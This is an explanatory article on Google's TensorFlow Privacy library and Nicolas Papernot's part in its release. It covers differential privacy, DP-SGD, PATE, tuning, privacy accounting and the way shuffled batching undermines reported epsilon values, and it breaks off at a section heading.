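# TensorFlow Privacy and Nicolas Papernot's part in its release

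## What the library is and what Papernot contributed

TensorFlow Privacy is an open-source Python library for training machine-learning models on sensitive data. Google announced it in March 2019 as a companion to TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. The library is designed to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's or one example's data can change the output of a computation. Nicolas Papernot, then a research scientist at Google's deep-learning group, Google Brain, was one of several people behind the library and wrote its introductory tutorial.

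A model should learn patterns that hold across its training data, for instance that smokers are more likely to have heart disease. Ordinary training also makes it memorise details of individual examples, especially rare ones, which someone who can query or inspect the finished model may recover. *Introducing TensorFlow Privacy* (Radebaugh and Erlingsson, 2019) compared two language models of the same design, one trained ordinarily and one with differential privacy, on financial news from a standard text collection. Both models gave high scores to over 98 percent of the training sequences. The ordinary model had also memorised oddities, such as a long string of unrelated words and a sentence partly in Polish, which the private model scored very low. The ordinary model completely memorised a random sentence planted just once in the training data, while the private model learned nothing about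 such a sentence unless it occurred many times. Perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 1.19 for the private model and 1.13 for the ordinary one, and the odd sentences account for at least part of the difference.

Removing names from the data does not solve the problem. *Privacy and machine learning* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest for which Netflix released a set of film ratings without names. Researchers matched some of the ratings to public ones on the film site IMDb and so recovered ratings that the users had never made public. Unlike this kind of anonymisation, differential privacy does not depend on a guess about what else an attacker knows.

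### The guarantee

The library's technical paper, by McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, contains the formal definition. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, here a whole training run, and let X and X′ be two neighbouring datasets. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

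Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is the slack allowed on that limit. Smaller values of either mean stronger privacy. In an August 2019 talk, *Machine Learning at Scale with Differential Privacy in TensorFlow*, Papernot reported a model for recognising handwritten digits with an epsilon of 1.19 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. Since e^1.19 is about 3.3, an outcome that has a 1 percent chance without Jane Smith's record can have at most about a 3.3 percent chance with it, plus one in 100,000. Another model in the talk had an epsilon of 7.10, which raises the factor to about 1,200, so the inequality does not limit how likely that 1 percent outcome could become.

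In the tutorial, Papernot describes delta as a bound on the probability that the privacy guarantee fails, and advises setting it below one divided by the number of training examples. The MNIST digit dataset has 60,000 training examples, so he sets delta to 10⁻⁵.

The privacy guarantee described by the two numbers depends on which datasets count as neighbours. McMahan and colleagues use add-or-remove adjacency, in which one dataset has one more unit than the other. If neighbours may instead differ by having one unit replaced, epsilon doubles. Papernot does not draw this distinction in the tutorial, where a change to one example can mean adding it, removing it or altering its values.

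The unit of data that the guarantee protects matters even more. Example-level privacy hides whether a given training example was in the data. A person who contributed 500 messages has the stated protection for each message, but much weaker protection for all 500 together. User-level privacy treats everything from one person as a single unit. Radebaugh and Erlingsson wrote of guarantees that models do not remember details about "any specific user". At the stated epsilon, that is true of user-level training, or of data in which each person supplies one example.

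The library obtains the guarantee by using differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). This method clips each example's gradient, which is the change to the model computed from that example, and adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Clipping limits how much any one example can change the model, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

### From research code to a public library

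Abadi, McMahan and colleagues developed the algorithm for deep neural networks before the library existed, in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). They also introduced a much tighter way of calculating the total privacy loss over many training steps. They released their research code in the TensorFlow models repository, a public collection of model and research code. Its two main parts clipped gradients and added noise, and tracked the privacy loss. The routine for computing a separate gradient for each example did not handle convolutional layers, the standard component of image models, so for colour images the researchers used layers already trained on public data and left them fixed.

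TensorFlow Privacy got its own repository on 21 December 2018, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Its README says that it supersedes the older differential-privacy folder in the models repository. McMahan and colleagues had presented the first version of the technical paper that month at a NeurIPS workshop on privacy-preserving machine learning in Montréal, and they revised it in early March 2019. Carey Radebaugh, a product manager, and Úlfar Erlingsson, a research scientist and co-author of the paper, publicly announced the library on 6 March.

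Radebaugh and Erlingsson said that users should need no expertise in privacy or its mathematics, and that those using standard TensorFlow tools should not have to change their model architectures or training procedures. They said it would often be enough to make some simple code changes and tune a few new settings.

In the technical paper, McMahan and colleagues separate the training procedure, the choice of privacy mechanism and the final calculation of epsilon and delta, because whoever writes the training code is probably not a specialist in differential privacy. If the calculation is separate, simple and well tested, a bug elsewhere in the code is less likely to make it wrong. Users still have to choose a value of epsilon and a unit of protection. Radebaugh and Erlingsson conceded that setting the new parameters "can be an art".

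### Papernot's part

Papernot worked closely with the inventors of DP-SGD but did not invent it himself. Seven other researchers wrote the 2016 paper on the method, and in later writing he credits it to that paper and two earlier ones, from 2013 and 2014. In 2017 he, Erlingsson and six of those seven researchers wrote *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (Abadi, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017), which reviews two recent approaches to private learning in light of computer security principles from the 1970s.

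Papernot was one of several contributors to the library. The technical paper has seven authors: Brendan McMahan, Galen Andrew, Erlingsson, Steve Chien, Ilya Mironov, Papernot and Peter Kairouz. At the launch, Radebaugh and Erlingsson thanked six contributors, including Papernot. The README lists Andrew, Chien and Papernot as contacts for questions. An early copy of the TensorFlow Privacy repository, with only eleven commits (recorded changes to the code) and a 2018 copyright line, lists the same three, so Papernot was involved before the announcement.

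These documents do not show how much of the code Papernot wrote. ecosyste.ms counts 835 commits by 64 people but does not break them down by name. The most active contributor made about a fifth of the commits, which is consistent with a joint effort.

His public explanations are easier to trace. On 26 March 2019, three weeks after the launch, he published the tutorial, *Machine Learning with Differential Privacy in TensorFlow*, on the CleverHans blog. It explains to readers who can already train a simple neural network what they need to change to train it privately. The library's repository has a copy, which the README recommends to newcomers as the detailed walkthrough.

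Papernot presented the library on 12 August at PEPR, a USENIX conference on privacy engineering, where his speaker biography lists him as co-author of "tf.Privacy". Erlingsson (2019) also presented it that October in *TensorFlow Privacy*, a talk for practitioners and decision makers. Papernot is now an associate professor at the University of Toronto and co-directs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

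Papernot used a picture to explain to the PEPR audience why noise need not ruin learning. If each bit of one individual's training data is flipped with a probability of 25 percent, no single bit can be trusted, but the overall picture remains. The analogy is loose, because DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients rather than the data, but it shows that random errors largely cancel out over many data points while still obscuring each one.

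### PATE beside DP-SGD

Before working on the library, Papernot developed a different method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), with Abadi, Erlingsson, Goodfellow and Kunal Talwar. The PATE paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2017. In the tutorial, he presents DP-SGD and PATE as two ways to achieve the same goal.

PATE first splits the private data into parts that do not overlap. A separate model, called a "teacher", is trained on each part using any training method, so one person's record, say Jane Smith's, affects only one teacher. To label a new input, PATE counts the teachers' predictions for each class as votes, adds random noise to the counts and returns the class with the highest noisy count. When nearly all teachers agree, changing one vote does not affect the result, and the noise usually does not either. Papernot and Goodfellow also describe a close vote among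 four teachers. Jane's record changes one teacher's prediction to "cancer", which ties the vote at two against two. The noise then makes either answer equally likely, so the result does not expose her.

Every label the teachers give out adds to the privacy loss, and publishing the teachers is unsafe because their parameters may contain private details. PATE therefore adds a final model, the "student", which learns from public inputs labelled by the noisy vote. Once the student is trained, the privacy loss stops growing, and the developers can discard the teachers and the private data. The MNIST demonstration code uses 250 teachers and trains the student on 1,000 labelled inputs.

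Papernot says that DP-SGD makes fewer assumptions about the task than PATE but requires changes to the training algorithm. PATE in this form needs a task with classes to vote on, enough private data to split many ways, and a supply of unlabelled public inputs, which could be hard to find for hospital records. DP-SGD needs none of the three, which makes it the more natural core for a general library, although the repository also has an example implementation of PATE. But Papernot and Thakurta note in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy*, a guide on the website of the US standards agency NIST, that PATE-type methods are in some cases more accurate than DP-SGD at the same level of privacy.

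### Privacy and generalisation

PATE is also Papernot's best illustration of a broader argument, that privacy and good learning can support each other. A model that memorises Jane Smith's record violates her privacy, and it also overfits, which makes it worse for other patients with similar records. In PATE, when the teachers strongly agree on a label, the label is more likely to be correct and releasing it causes less privacy loss. Papernot and Goodfellow describe a refined version that gives no label when too few teachers agree. Its student reaches comparable accuracy with a lower total privacy loss.

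The argument holds in only one direction, as Papernot and Abhradeep Thakurta, a colleague at Google Brain, explained in October 2021 in a longer version of their guide, *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*. A differentially private algorithm that does well on its training data will also do well on new data. But a model can generalise well and still leak information about its training data, because generalisation concerns the average case, while privacy has to cover everyone, including outliers.

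A differentially private model should perform about as well on new data as it did in training, but that helps only if it did well in training. Abadi and colleagues found only a small gap between training and test accuracy in their private models. Privacy still lowered accuracy in Papernot's MNIST results, from 99.0 percent without it to 97.0 percent at an epsilon of 7.10 and 95.0 percent at 1.19.

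The loss is unlikely to affect all groups equally. Papernot and Thakurta give the example of patients with uncommon conditions, from whom a private model learns little because there are so few. For such groups, memorisation and useful learning are difficult to separate. Papernot later co-wrote a paper whose title states a related point, *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024, listed in the bibliography dblp). Self-supervised learning is training without human labels, so the result may not apply to the classifiers in the earlier posts, but it is evidence against any general claim that memorisation only harms a model.

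Papernot and Thakurta name two further obstacles to deployment. One is the extra computation, which DP-SGD needs because it handles each example's gradient separately. The other is the choice of epsilon. A smaller epsilon always gives a stronger guarantee, but no one can say in general how small is small enough, and useful accuracy often requires values at which the theoretical guarantee is weak. They suggest that developers also attack their own models to see how much leaks. Such a test helps to interpret epsilon but cannot replace it, because the test measures the success of only one kind of attacker, while the guarantee covers all of them.

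## Training a model with the library

To make a TensorFlow training script private, a developer changes the loss, which measures the model's error, and the optimizer, which updates the model's parameters. Ordinary code averages the loss over a batch of examples, but DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each example, which can't be recovered from the average. Papernot therefore keeps the loss as a vector with one value per example. In Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, a single argument turns off the averaging. The developer then replaces the optimizer with a private version, such as `DPKerasSGDOptimizer` in place of plain gradient descent, and gives it a clipping norm, a noise multiplier and a number of microbatches.

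Let C be the clipping norm, z the noise multiplier, B the batch size and η the learning rate. With one example per microbatch, each training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of each example's loss.
2. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is its length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation z·C to each coordinate of the sum.
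5. Divide the result by B.
6. Multiply by η and subtract from the parameters.

Clipping keeps a gradient's direction and limits its length to the clipping norm, C, so adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C. The standard deviation of the noise is C times a noise multiplier, so for a given multiplier the noise stays in proportion to that maximum change. Some papers report a noise figure that already includes C. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues warn in *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide mostly by Google researchers, that the privacy calculation needs the multiplier alone.

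The library can wrap most other TensorFlow optimizers in the same way, including Adam, which adapts its step sizes to past gradients. Adam then uses only gradients that already contain the noise, so its running statistics do not add to the privacy loss. But these statistics accumulate noise, and private Adam sometimes does worse than DP-SGD on tasks where ordinary Adam does better than ordinary gradient descent.

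Radebaugh and Erlingsson's promise that users can keep their model architectures holds only if each example's gradient depends on that example alone. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales every example by the mean and spread of its batch, breaks this condition. Each example then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer limits its total influence. Layer normalisation avoids this problem because it uses only one example at a time. Losses that compare pairs of examples also make gradients depend on more than one example, so they need special treatment.

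### One step by hand

For example, a model might have two parameters and a batch of two examples, with gradients (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8). The clipping norm is 1.5, the noise multiplier is 1.3 and the learning rate is 0.25, the same values as in TensorFlow's official Keras tutorial.

The first gradient has length 5, so clipping multiplies it by 1.5/5 = 0.3 and gives (0.9, 1.2). The second has length 1 and stays as it is. Their sum is (1.5, 2.0). The noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 in each coordinate. If the random draw is (−1.0, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.5, 2.5), the average is (0.25, 1.25), and the parameters change by (−0.0625, −0.3125). Without noise they would have changed by (−0.1875, −0.25).

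With a batch of two, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1.95/2 = 0.975 per coordinate, about as large as the averaged gradient (0.75, 1.0). A batch of 250 with the same mix of gradients has the same average, but the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1.95/250 = 0.0078 per coordinate, around 1 percent of the gradient.

Real models have many more coordinates, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of their number. The tutorial's small image network has 26,010 parameters. At 0.0078 per coordinate, the noise in each step has a total length of about 1.26, while clipping limits the averaged gradient to a length of 1.5. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next.

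### The DPQuery interface

An interface called DPQuery separates the training code from the privacy mechanism, as McMahan and colleagues intended. The optimizer computes gradients and passes them to a DPQuery object, which clips them, adds them up and returns a noisy result. The optimizer then uses this result as it would any other gradient.

According to TensorFlow's reference page, a DPQuery object starts each round with an empty total, processes each record and adds it to the total, then releases the result with noise. A record can be the gradient of one example or the average gradient of a microbatch. In federated learning, where users' devices train on their own data and send back only model updates, a record is one user's update. The same code can therefore support example-level or user-level privacy. The object can also carry information from one round to the next, so a mechanism can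 adjust its clipping norm during training. To use a different mechanism, developers can pass their own DPQuery to TensorFlow's `GenericDPSGDOptimizer` without changing the training loop.

Queries can also be nested, so that different layers have different clipping norms and noise levels. McMahan and colleagues give an example in which each record has two vectors, one of length at most 1 and the other of length at most 100, and one of the two is always zero. Clipping them separately makes no use of the fact that one is always zero. Treating them as one long vector with a single noise level adds either too much noise for the small vector to be useful or too little to protect the large one. They instead rescale both vectors to a common size, clip them jointly, add noise and scale them back.

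In the original design, a ledger records each sampling of a batch and each noisy sum. The accountant computes epsilon from the ledger after training. If someone later proves a tighter bound, users can recompute epsilon from the same records without retraining the model.

### Choosing the settings

Ponomareva and colleagues suggest fixing the batch size and the number of epochs (passes over the data) first, then the clipping norm, then the noise multiplier, and tuning the learning rate last. Each tuning run on private data may leak information about it, so they recommend tuning on similar public data where it exists.

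A larger batch reduces the noise in the average but needs more computation. It also uses each example more often, which raises epsilon unless the noise multiplier goes up. The tradeoff is worthwhile for a large dataset, because a batch K times larger cuts the noise in the average almost K times at the same epsilon and number of steps. The gains fade at a batch size of roughly n·√(ε/T), for n training examples and T steps. An MNIST run of 15 epochs with the tutorial's batch size of 256 takes about 3,500 steps. At an epsilon of 1.19, the formula gives a batch size of about 1,100, which is over four times as large and would take over four times as many epochs for the same number of steps.

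If memory is limited, the optimizer can accumulate clipped gradients over several small batches and add the noise once at the end, which changes neither the noise nor the guarantee. To reduce the computation needed for tuning, a developer can find the noise level that a model tolerates with small batches, then multiply z and B by the same factor until epsilon is low enough. This leaves the noise in the average gradient, z·C/B, unchanged. Two groups confirmed the approach for next-word prediction models, but it may fail where large batches make a model generalise worse.

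If the clipping norm is too low, clipping distorts the average gradient, because long gradients lose more than short ones. If it is too high, the optimizer adds more noise than the gradients warrant. The library scales the noise with the norm, so at a fixed noise multiplier, changing the norm does not change epsilon. Papernot told his 2019 audience that a lower clipping norm generally means stronger privacy, which would be true if the absolute amount of noise stayed the same.

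*Tutorials*, the guide to the library's example scripts, reports that clipping norms from 0.5 to 1.0 worked reasonably well in earlier experiments. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a more systematic search, in which the developer sets the noise to zero, tries clipping norms such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and keeps the smallest one that lowers accuracy only slightly.

Raising the **noise multiplier** lowers epsilon and usually lowers accuracy. McMahan and colleagues say that a value near 1 typically gives a reasonable guarantee, and *Tutorials* gives about 0.3 as the minimum for a rigorous one. The developer still needs to calculate epsilon, because it also depends on the batch size, the size of the dataset and the number of steps. Once those are fixed, the developer can search for the multiplier that gives the desired epsilon.

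A higher learning rate makes each update larger, including its noise. TensorFlow's tutorial suggests that a low rate may help when updates are noisy. But the best rate can also be higher than in ordinary training, because clipping shortens the gradients. In *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2020), Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues found that the best rate on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, was 0.33 for DP-SGD and 0.11 for ordinary gradient descent. The learning rate and clipping norm need tuning together, because if every gradient exceeds the norm, halving the norm and doubling the rate gives exactly the same update.

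The number of microbatches must divide the batch size evenly, and by default each microbatch holds one example. Using fewer, larger microbatches speeds up training but usually lowers accuracy. In Papernot's example, a batch of 256 split into 32 microbatches needs only 32 clipping operations, each on the average of eight gradients. The optimizer then divides the noise by 32 instead of 256, so the final average has eight times as much noise at the same clipping norm, and keeping the privacy guarantee requires doubling that noise. A lower clipping norm may recover some of the lost accuracy, because an average of eight gradients tends to have a smaller norm than a single gradient.

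### Early results on digits and text

*Tutorials* lists the settings behind the MNIST results that Papernot presented in 2019. Each accuracy is the average of ten runs, with a standard deviation below 0.3 percent. Delta is 10⁻⁵ in the private runs, and the batch size is 256 with one example per microbatch. Optax, a library built on Google's JAX framework, has an example called *Differentially private convolutional neural network on MNIST* with the same settings and roughly the same expected accuracies.

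| Epsilon | Noise multiplier | Clipping norm | Learning rate | Epochs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | – | – | 0.1 | 20 | 99.0% |
| 7.10 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 45 | 97.0% |
| 3.01 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 60 | 96.6% |
| 1.19 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 15 | 95.0% |

The private models make three to five times as many errors as the ordinary one. Going from an epsilon of 3.01 to 7.10 raises accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The rows differ in several settings at once, so they show what a user could achieve at each epsilon but not the effect of any one setting. In the run that ended at an epsilon of 3.01, the first epoch brought epsilon to 1.03 and accuracy to 77.4 percent. The remaining 59 epochs added about 2 to epsilon and 19 percentage points to accuracy. The official Keras tutorial stops after three epochs, so running it as written gives a lower accuracy than those in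 the table. The run printed in the tutorial reached 91.6 percent.

Accuracy does not show whether a model has memorised rare examples. The launch post addressed that question by comparing two language models, one of them private, trained on a news collection called the Penn Treebank. Radebaugh and Erlingsson picked the post's examples of odd sentences by hand, but a full inspection confirmed that the training sentences to which the private model assigned low probability were generally unlike financial news. Such sentences account for part of the gap in perplexity between the two models, so the gap on ordinary financial prose may be smaller than the overall gap.

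The planted sentence in the same experiment is a "canary", a random sequence that researchers insert in the training data to measure how strongly a model memorises it. Carlini and colleagues had developed this test in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) and applied it to Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests text as people write emails. They found that common remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training early, did not prevent memorisation. Radebaugh and Erlingsson add that DP-SGD protects against memorising a single canary even when epsilon is far too large to guarantee anything in theory. They give no epsilon for the language model, so its result cannot be compared with the MNIST results by epsilon.

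### Changing the model to suit the method

The MNIST results came from a network designed for ordinary training. In 2020 Papernot and colleagues argued that developers should choose the architecture with privacy in mind from the start. They studied the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. In an MNIST model with ReLU, the first layer's activations grew about three times as large under DP-SGD as in ordinary training. Larger activations produce larger gradients, and clipping discards more of their information.

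They replaced ReLU with a "tempered sigmoid", a function whose output stays within fixed limits:

φ(x) = s / (1 + e^(−Tx)) − o.

Here s sets the range of the output, T the steepness of the curve and o the offset. With s = 2, T = 2 and o = 1, the function is tanh, which did about as well as the best alternatives and adds no settings to tune. The comparison below uses tanh. Papernot and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each activation function, so the gain does not come from tuning only the new one.

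| Dataset | Epsilon | DP-SGD with ReLU | DP-SGD with tanh | No privacy (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.93 | 96.6% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| FashionMNIST | 2.7 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.53 | 61.6% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

The change closed more than half of the accuracy gap on the first two datasets and just under a third on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the reported epsilons leave out the privacy loss from tuning, and that the best activation function may depend on the rest of the architecture. A later automated search over architectures favoured a different function, SELU. The general argument for designing with privacy in mind is more convincing than the specific case for tanh.

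De and colleagues showed in 2022 that large, carefully tuned models could improve the best private CIFAR-10 result by about 10 percent, overturning the assumption behind these experiments that private training calls for small models. Private models still performed much worse than non-private ones on difficult tasks. The best private model trained only on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reached 32.4 percent accuracy at an epsilon of 8, while the same model reached 76.8 percent without privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues wrote in 2023 that larger datasets, more computation and models already trained on public data were more promising than any single change of architecture.

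### Why private training is slow

Graphics processors are fast because they handle many examples at once, so machine-learning frameworks compute the gradient of a whole batch directly. For a fully connected layer, one large matrix multiplication produces the sum over all examples without storing their separate gradients. DP-SGD needs those separate gradients because it clips each one before summing them. The simplest solution is to process the examples one by one, which leaves most of the processor idle. Carlini and colleagues found their private training, based on TensorFlow Privacy, 10 to 100 times slower than standard training.

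The library's first remedy was microbatches, which add noise as described above. Vectorisation avoids the extra noise by computing many separate gradients in parallel and still clipping each one. In *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization*, Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath (2020) rebuilt the core of TensorFlow Privacy, which had vectorised only the gradients, to vectorise the model's predictions as well. In their tests of the rebuilt version with batches of 128, an epoch on MNIST took 32.5 seconds without vectorisation and 9.1 seconds with it. Adding a compiler that generates code for the specific hardware cut the time to 6.3 seconds.

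The rebuilt version also used memory more efficiently. On a 12-gigabyte graphics card, the largest batch that fitted for a CIFAR-10 model rose from 104 examples to 1,944 without the compiler, and from 168 to 3,144 with it. DP-SGD benefits greatly from large batches, so this improvement can help accuracy as well as speed.

Subramani and colleagues then worked with Google engineers to add a variant of their code to the library. In December 2020 TensorFlow Privacy's README announced a vectorised optimizer and advised users to try it first and use the original only if it failed. Vectorisation still requires storing a separate gradient for every example, so memory continues to limit the batch size.

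Fast clipping, which the library added in February 2023 for models built from dense and embedding layers, removes much of that burden. It uses a method from Goodfellow's *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015) to find the length of each example's gradient without computing the gradient itself. In a dense layer, an example's gradient consists of every product of one input value and one output gradient. Its squared length is therefore the squared length of the inputs times the squared length of the output gradients. With inputs (1, 2) and output gradients (3, 1), the four products are 3, 1, 6 and 2, and their squares add up to 50. Multiplying the two squared lengths gives the same answer, 5 × 10 = 50, and the saving grows with the size of the layer.

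For each example, adding the squared lengths for all layers gives the squared length of the full gradient, which determines the clipping factor. The optimizer multiplies each example's loss by its factor and computes the gradient of the whole batch in the ordinary way, which yields exactly the sum of the clipped gradients. This takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while ordinary training takes one of each.

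The method is less efficient for text. When a layer processes a sequence, an example's gradient is a sum over all positions, and its length depends on how each position interacts with every other. The memory for this calculation grows with the square of the sequence length, as *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) explains, so computing the full gradients can be more efficient for long sequences. Embedding layers store a list of numbers for each word or category. An example changes only the entries it uses, but the optimizer must add noise to every entry, or the privacy guarantee fails. The February 2023 release did not support the method for convolutional layers, so the network in the library's own MNIST tutorial could not use it.

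## Computing and checking the privacy guarantee

A separate program called an accountant computes epsilon from four inputs: the sampling rate q (the probability that a given example enters a batch), the noise multiplier z, the number of training steps T and a chosen delta. It doesn't use the data or the model, so a developer can run it before training as well as after.

### From one step to epsilon

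The accountant works in Rényi differential privacy (RDP), a variant of differential privacy whose costs add up simply over training steps. Let P and Q be the distributions of one step's output with and without a particular example. For any order α above 1, the accountant bounds the Rényi divergence

D_α(P‖Q) = ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1).

The ratio P/Q measures how strongly an output indicates that the example was present, and E_Q is the average over outputs drawn from Q. A higher order gives more weight to rare outputs with a very large ratio.

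If the example takes part in every step, Gaussian noise gives a cost of α/(2z²) per step. Under Poisson sampling, which includes every example independently with probability q, the example sits out most steps and the cost is much lower. For a whole-number order it is

R(α) = ln( Σ C(α,k) · (1−q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2z²)) ) / (α − 1),

where k runs from 0 to α and C(α,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. The cost of the whole run is T·R(α), and the simplest conversion to epsilon is

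ε = T·R(α) + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Every order gives a valid epsilon, so the accountant computes epsilon at many orders and keeps the smallest value. As the order increases, the first term grows and the second shrinks. In his walkthrough, Papernot (2019) uses orders from 1.1 to 10.9 in steps of 0.1, then whole numbers from 12 to 63.

TensorFlow's Keras tutorial has 60,000 examples and batches of 250, so q is 1/240. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, it trains for three epochs, or 720 steps. At order 18 each step costs about 0.000157 and the whole run 0.113. With delta at 10⁻⁵, the simple conversion adds 0.677, for an epsilon of 0.790. The tutorial prints 0.563, also at order 18, because the tool uses a tighter conversion, which the source code of Google's accounting library, dp_accounting, calls an improved bound:

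ε = T·R(α) + ln((α−1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1).

Here the three terms are 0.113, −0.057 and 0.507, which add up to 0.563.

The sentence beneath that output gives epsilon as 1.18. An older copy of TensorFlow's notebook has the same sentence and the same settings, except that it trains for 15 epochs, or 3,600 steps. For that run, the simple conversion gives 1.18 (at order 17) and the newer, tighter one gives 0.94. Someone evidently shortened the run without updating the sentence, which explains the mismatch. Papernot's 2019 figure of 1.19 for a nearly identical run would also fall just below 1 under the newer conversion.

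That drop from 1.18 to 0.94 needs no retraining, and McMahan and colleagues designed their ledger to allow this kind of gain. The ledger stores the sampling probability and dataset size for each batch, and the clipping norm S and noise standard deviation σ for each noisy sum. If one step releases several sums from the same batch, the accountant first merges them into a single release with noise multiplier 1/√(Σ(S/σ)²). For example, two sums that each have a multiplier of 2 count as one with a multiplier of 1.41.

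The accountant uses the ledger's record of the noise the code added, so a mistake in the code that chose the settings cannot distort the result. The tutorial's function lacks this protection because the developer enters the settings by hand. Neither method can check that the training code drew its batches at random.

### Poisson sampling and shuffling

The tutorial's code does not use Poisson sampling. Keras shuffles the data before each epoch and cuts it into 240 batches of 250, so every example appears exactly once per epoch. If the analysis ignores the randomness of the shuffling, each example takes part in three Gaussian releases, which have a combined Rényi divergence of 3α/(2 × 1.3²), or 0.888α. The simple conversion turns this into an epsilon of about 7.3. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses an exact formula for batches in a fixed order, which gives about 6.1.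 An epsilon of 0.563 allows the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of 1.8, and an epsilon of 6.1 by a factor of about 450.

Random sampling strengthens privacy because an attacker does not know which steps used a given example. Shuffling also creates some uncertainty and is never worse for privacy than a fixed order. But with shuffling, each example appears in only one batch per epoch, so the steps are not independent, and the accountant cannot analyse them separately and add up the privacy losses.

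Researchers knew of the mismatch from the start. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues point out in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) that the 2016 paper on DP-SGD describes forming batches by shuffling in practice but assuming independent sampling "for ease of analysis". In 2018 McMahan and colleagues, including Papernot, listed shuffling as the most common way to form batches and wrote that no tight analysis of it was known. Papernot's walkthrough a few months later did not mention the problem.

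TensorFlow has deprecated the function used to compute the tutorial's 0.563. Its replacement, *tf_privacy.compute_dp_sgd_privacy_statement*, produces a written report instead of a single number, and the report states the assumption. In slides on their work, Chua and colleagues reproduce the report for 10,000 examples, batches of 64, a noise multiplier of 2.0, five epochs and a delta of 10⁻⁶. It gives an epsilon of 12.595 if each example occurs once per epoch and 1.199 under Poisson sampling. According to a footnote, Poisson sampling is unusual in practice, but for shuffled data "it is believed that the actual epsilon should be closer to" the lower figure.

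Chua and colleagues showed that this belief can be badly wrong. They considered one epoch of 10,000 steps with a delta of 10⁻⁶. At a noise multiplier of 0.5, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling, above 10.994 with shuffling and about 10.997 with a fixed order, so shuffling gives almost no more privacy than a fixed order. At a multiplier of 1.3, epsilon is below 0.031 with Poisson sampling, about 3.6 with a fixed order and somewhere between 0.26 and 3.6 with shuffling. The footnote may therefore be right at this noise level, but even the lowest possible value for shuffling is over eight times the Poisson figure.

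Their proof uses a deliberately awkward dataset. The target example's gradient is +1 and every other example's is −1. Each batch of size b therefore sums to −b, except the one containing the target, which sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if the target's gradient is set to zero. An attacker who sees all the noisy sums can judge how far the largest one is above −b, so the other examples help reveal which batch contains the target. Under Poisson sampling, the analysis does not depend on the other examples.

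For the tutorial, which uses 240 batches per epoch, a noise multiplier of 1.3 and a delta of 10⁻⁵, the same calculation puts epsilon above 1.7 after one epoch, and two more epochs cannot lower it. The correct epsilon for the tutorial's shuffled run is therefore between 1.7 and 6.1, so the printed 0.563 is not a valid guarantee.

A rule of thumb in TensorFlow's guide *Measure Privacy* has the same weakness. The guide recommends a noise multiplier of around 0.3 to 0.5 for an epsilon of at most 10, but at 0.5, epsilon already exceeds 10 after one epoch of shuffled training in the example above.

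### Measuring the leak by attack

These lower bounds come from a simplified mechanism and the worst possible data, whereas an audit measures the leak from actual training runs. The auditor trains many models, some with a target example and some without, and an attacker guesses which models were trained with it. The attacker's error rates give a minimum for epsilon. For example, if the attacker wrongly reports the target in at most 1 percent of the runs without it and misses it in at most half of the runs with it, epsilon must be at least ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. Auditors use upper confidence limits for the two error rates so that lucky guesses are not mistaken for a leak.

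Annamalai, Balle and colleagues audited shuffled DP-SGD in this way in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) and found leaks up to four times as large as the claimed epsilon. For a small image network trained on FashionMNIST with a claimed epsilon of 1.0, they measured at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The second result is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, since a better attack might find a larger leak. The gaps often appeared only with small batches and fairly strong attackers, who could insert their own gradients into training.

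Annamalai and colleagues also tested two shuffling shortcuts that leak more than a full shuffle. At a claimed epsilon of 0.1, they measured 0.29 when shuffling only part of the data at a time and 1.00 when forming the batches before shuffling them. They found such shortcuts in 2.6 percent of the public repositories they examined for ordinary, non-private training. TensorFlow users can easily end up shuffling only partially, because the framework's standard shuffle function draws from a buffer, and a buffer smaller than the dataset mixes only nearby examples.

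### Making the sampling match the analysis

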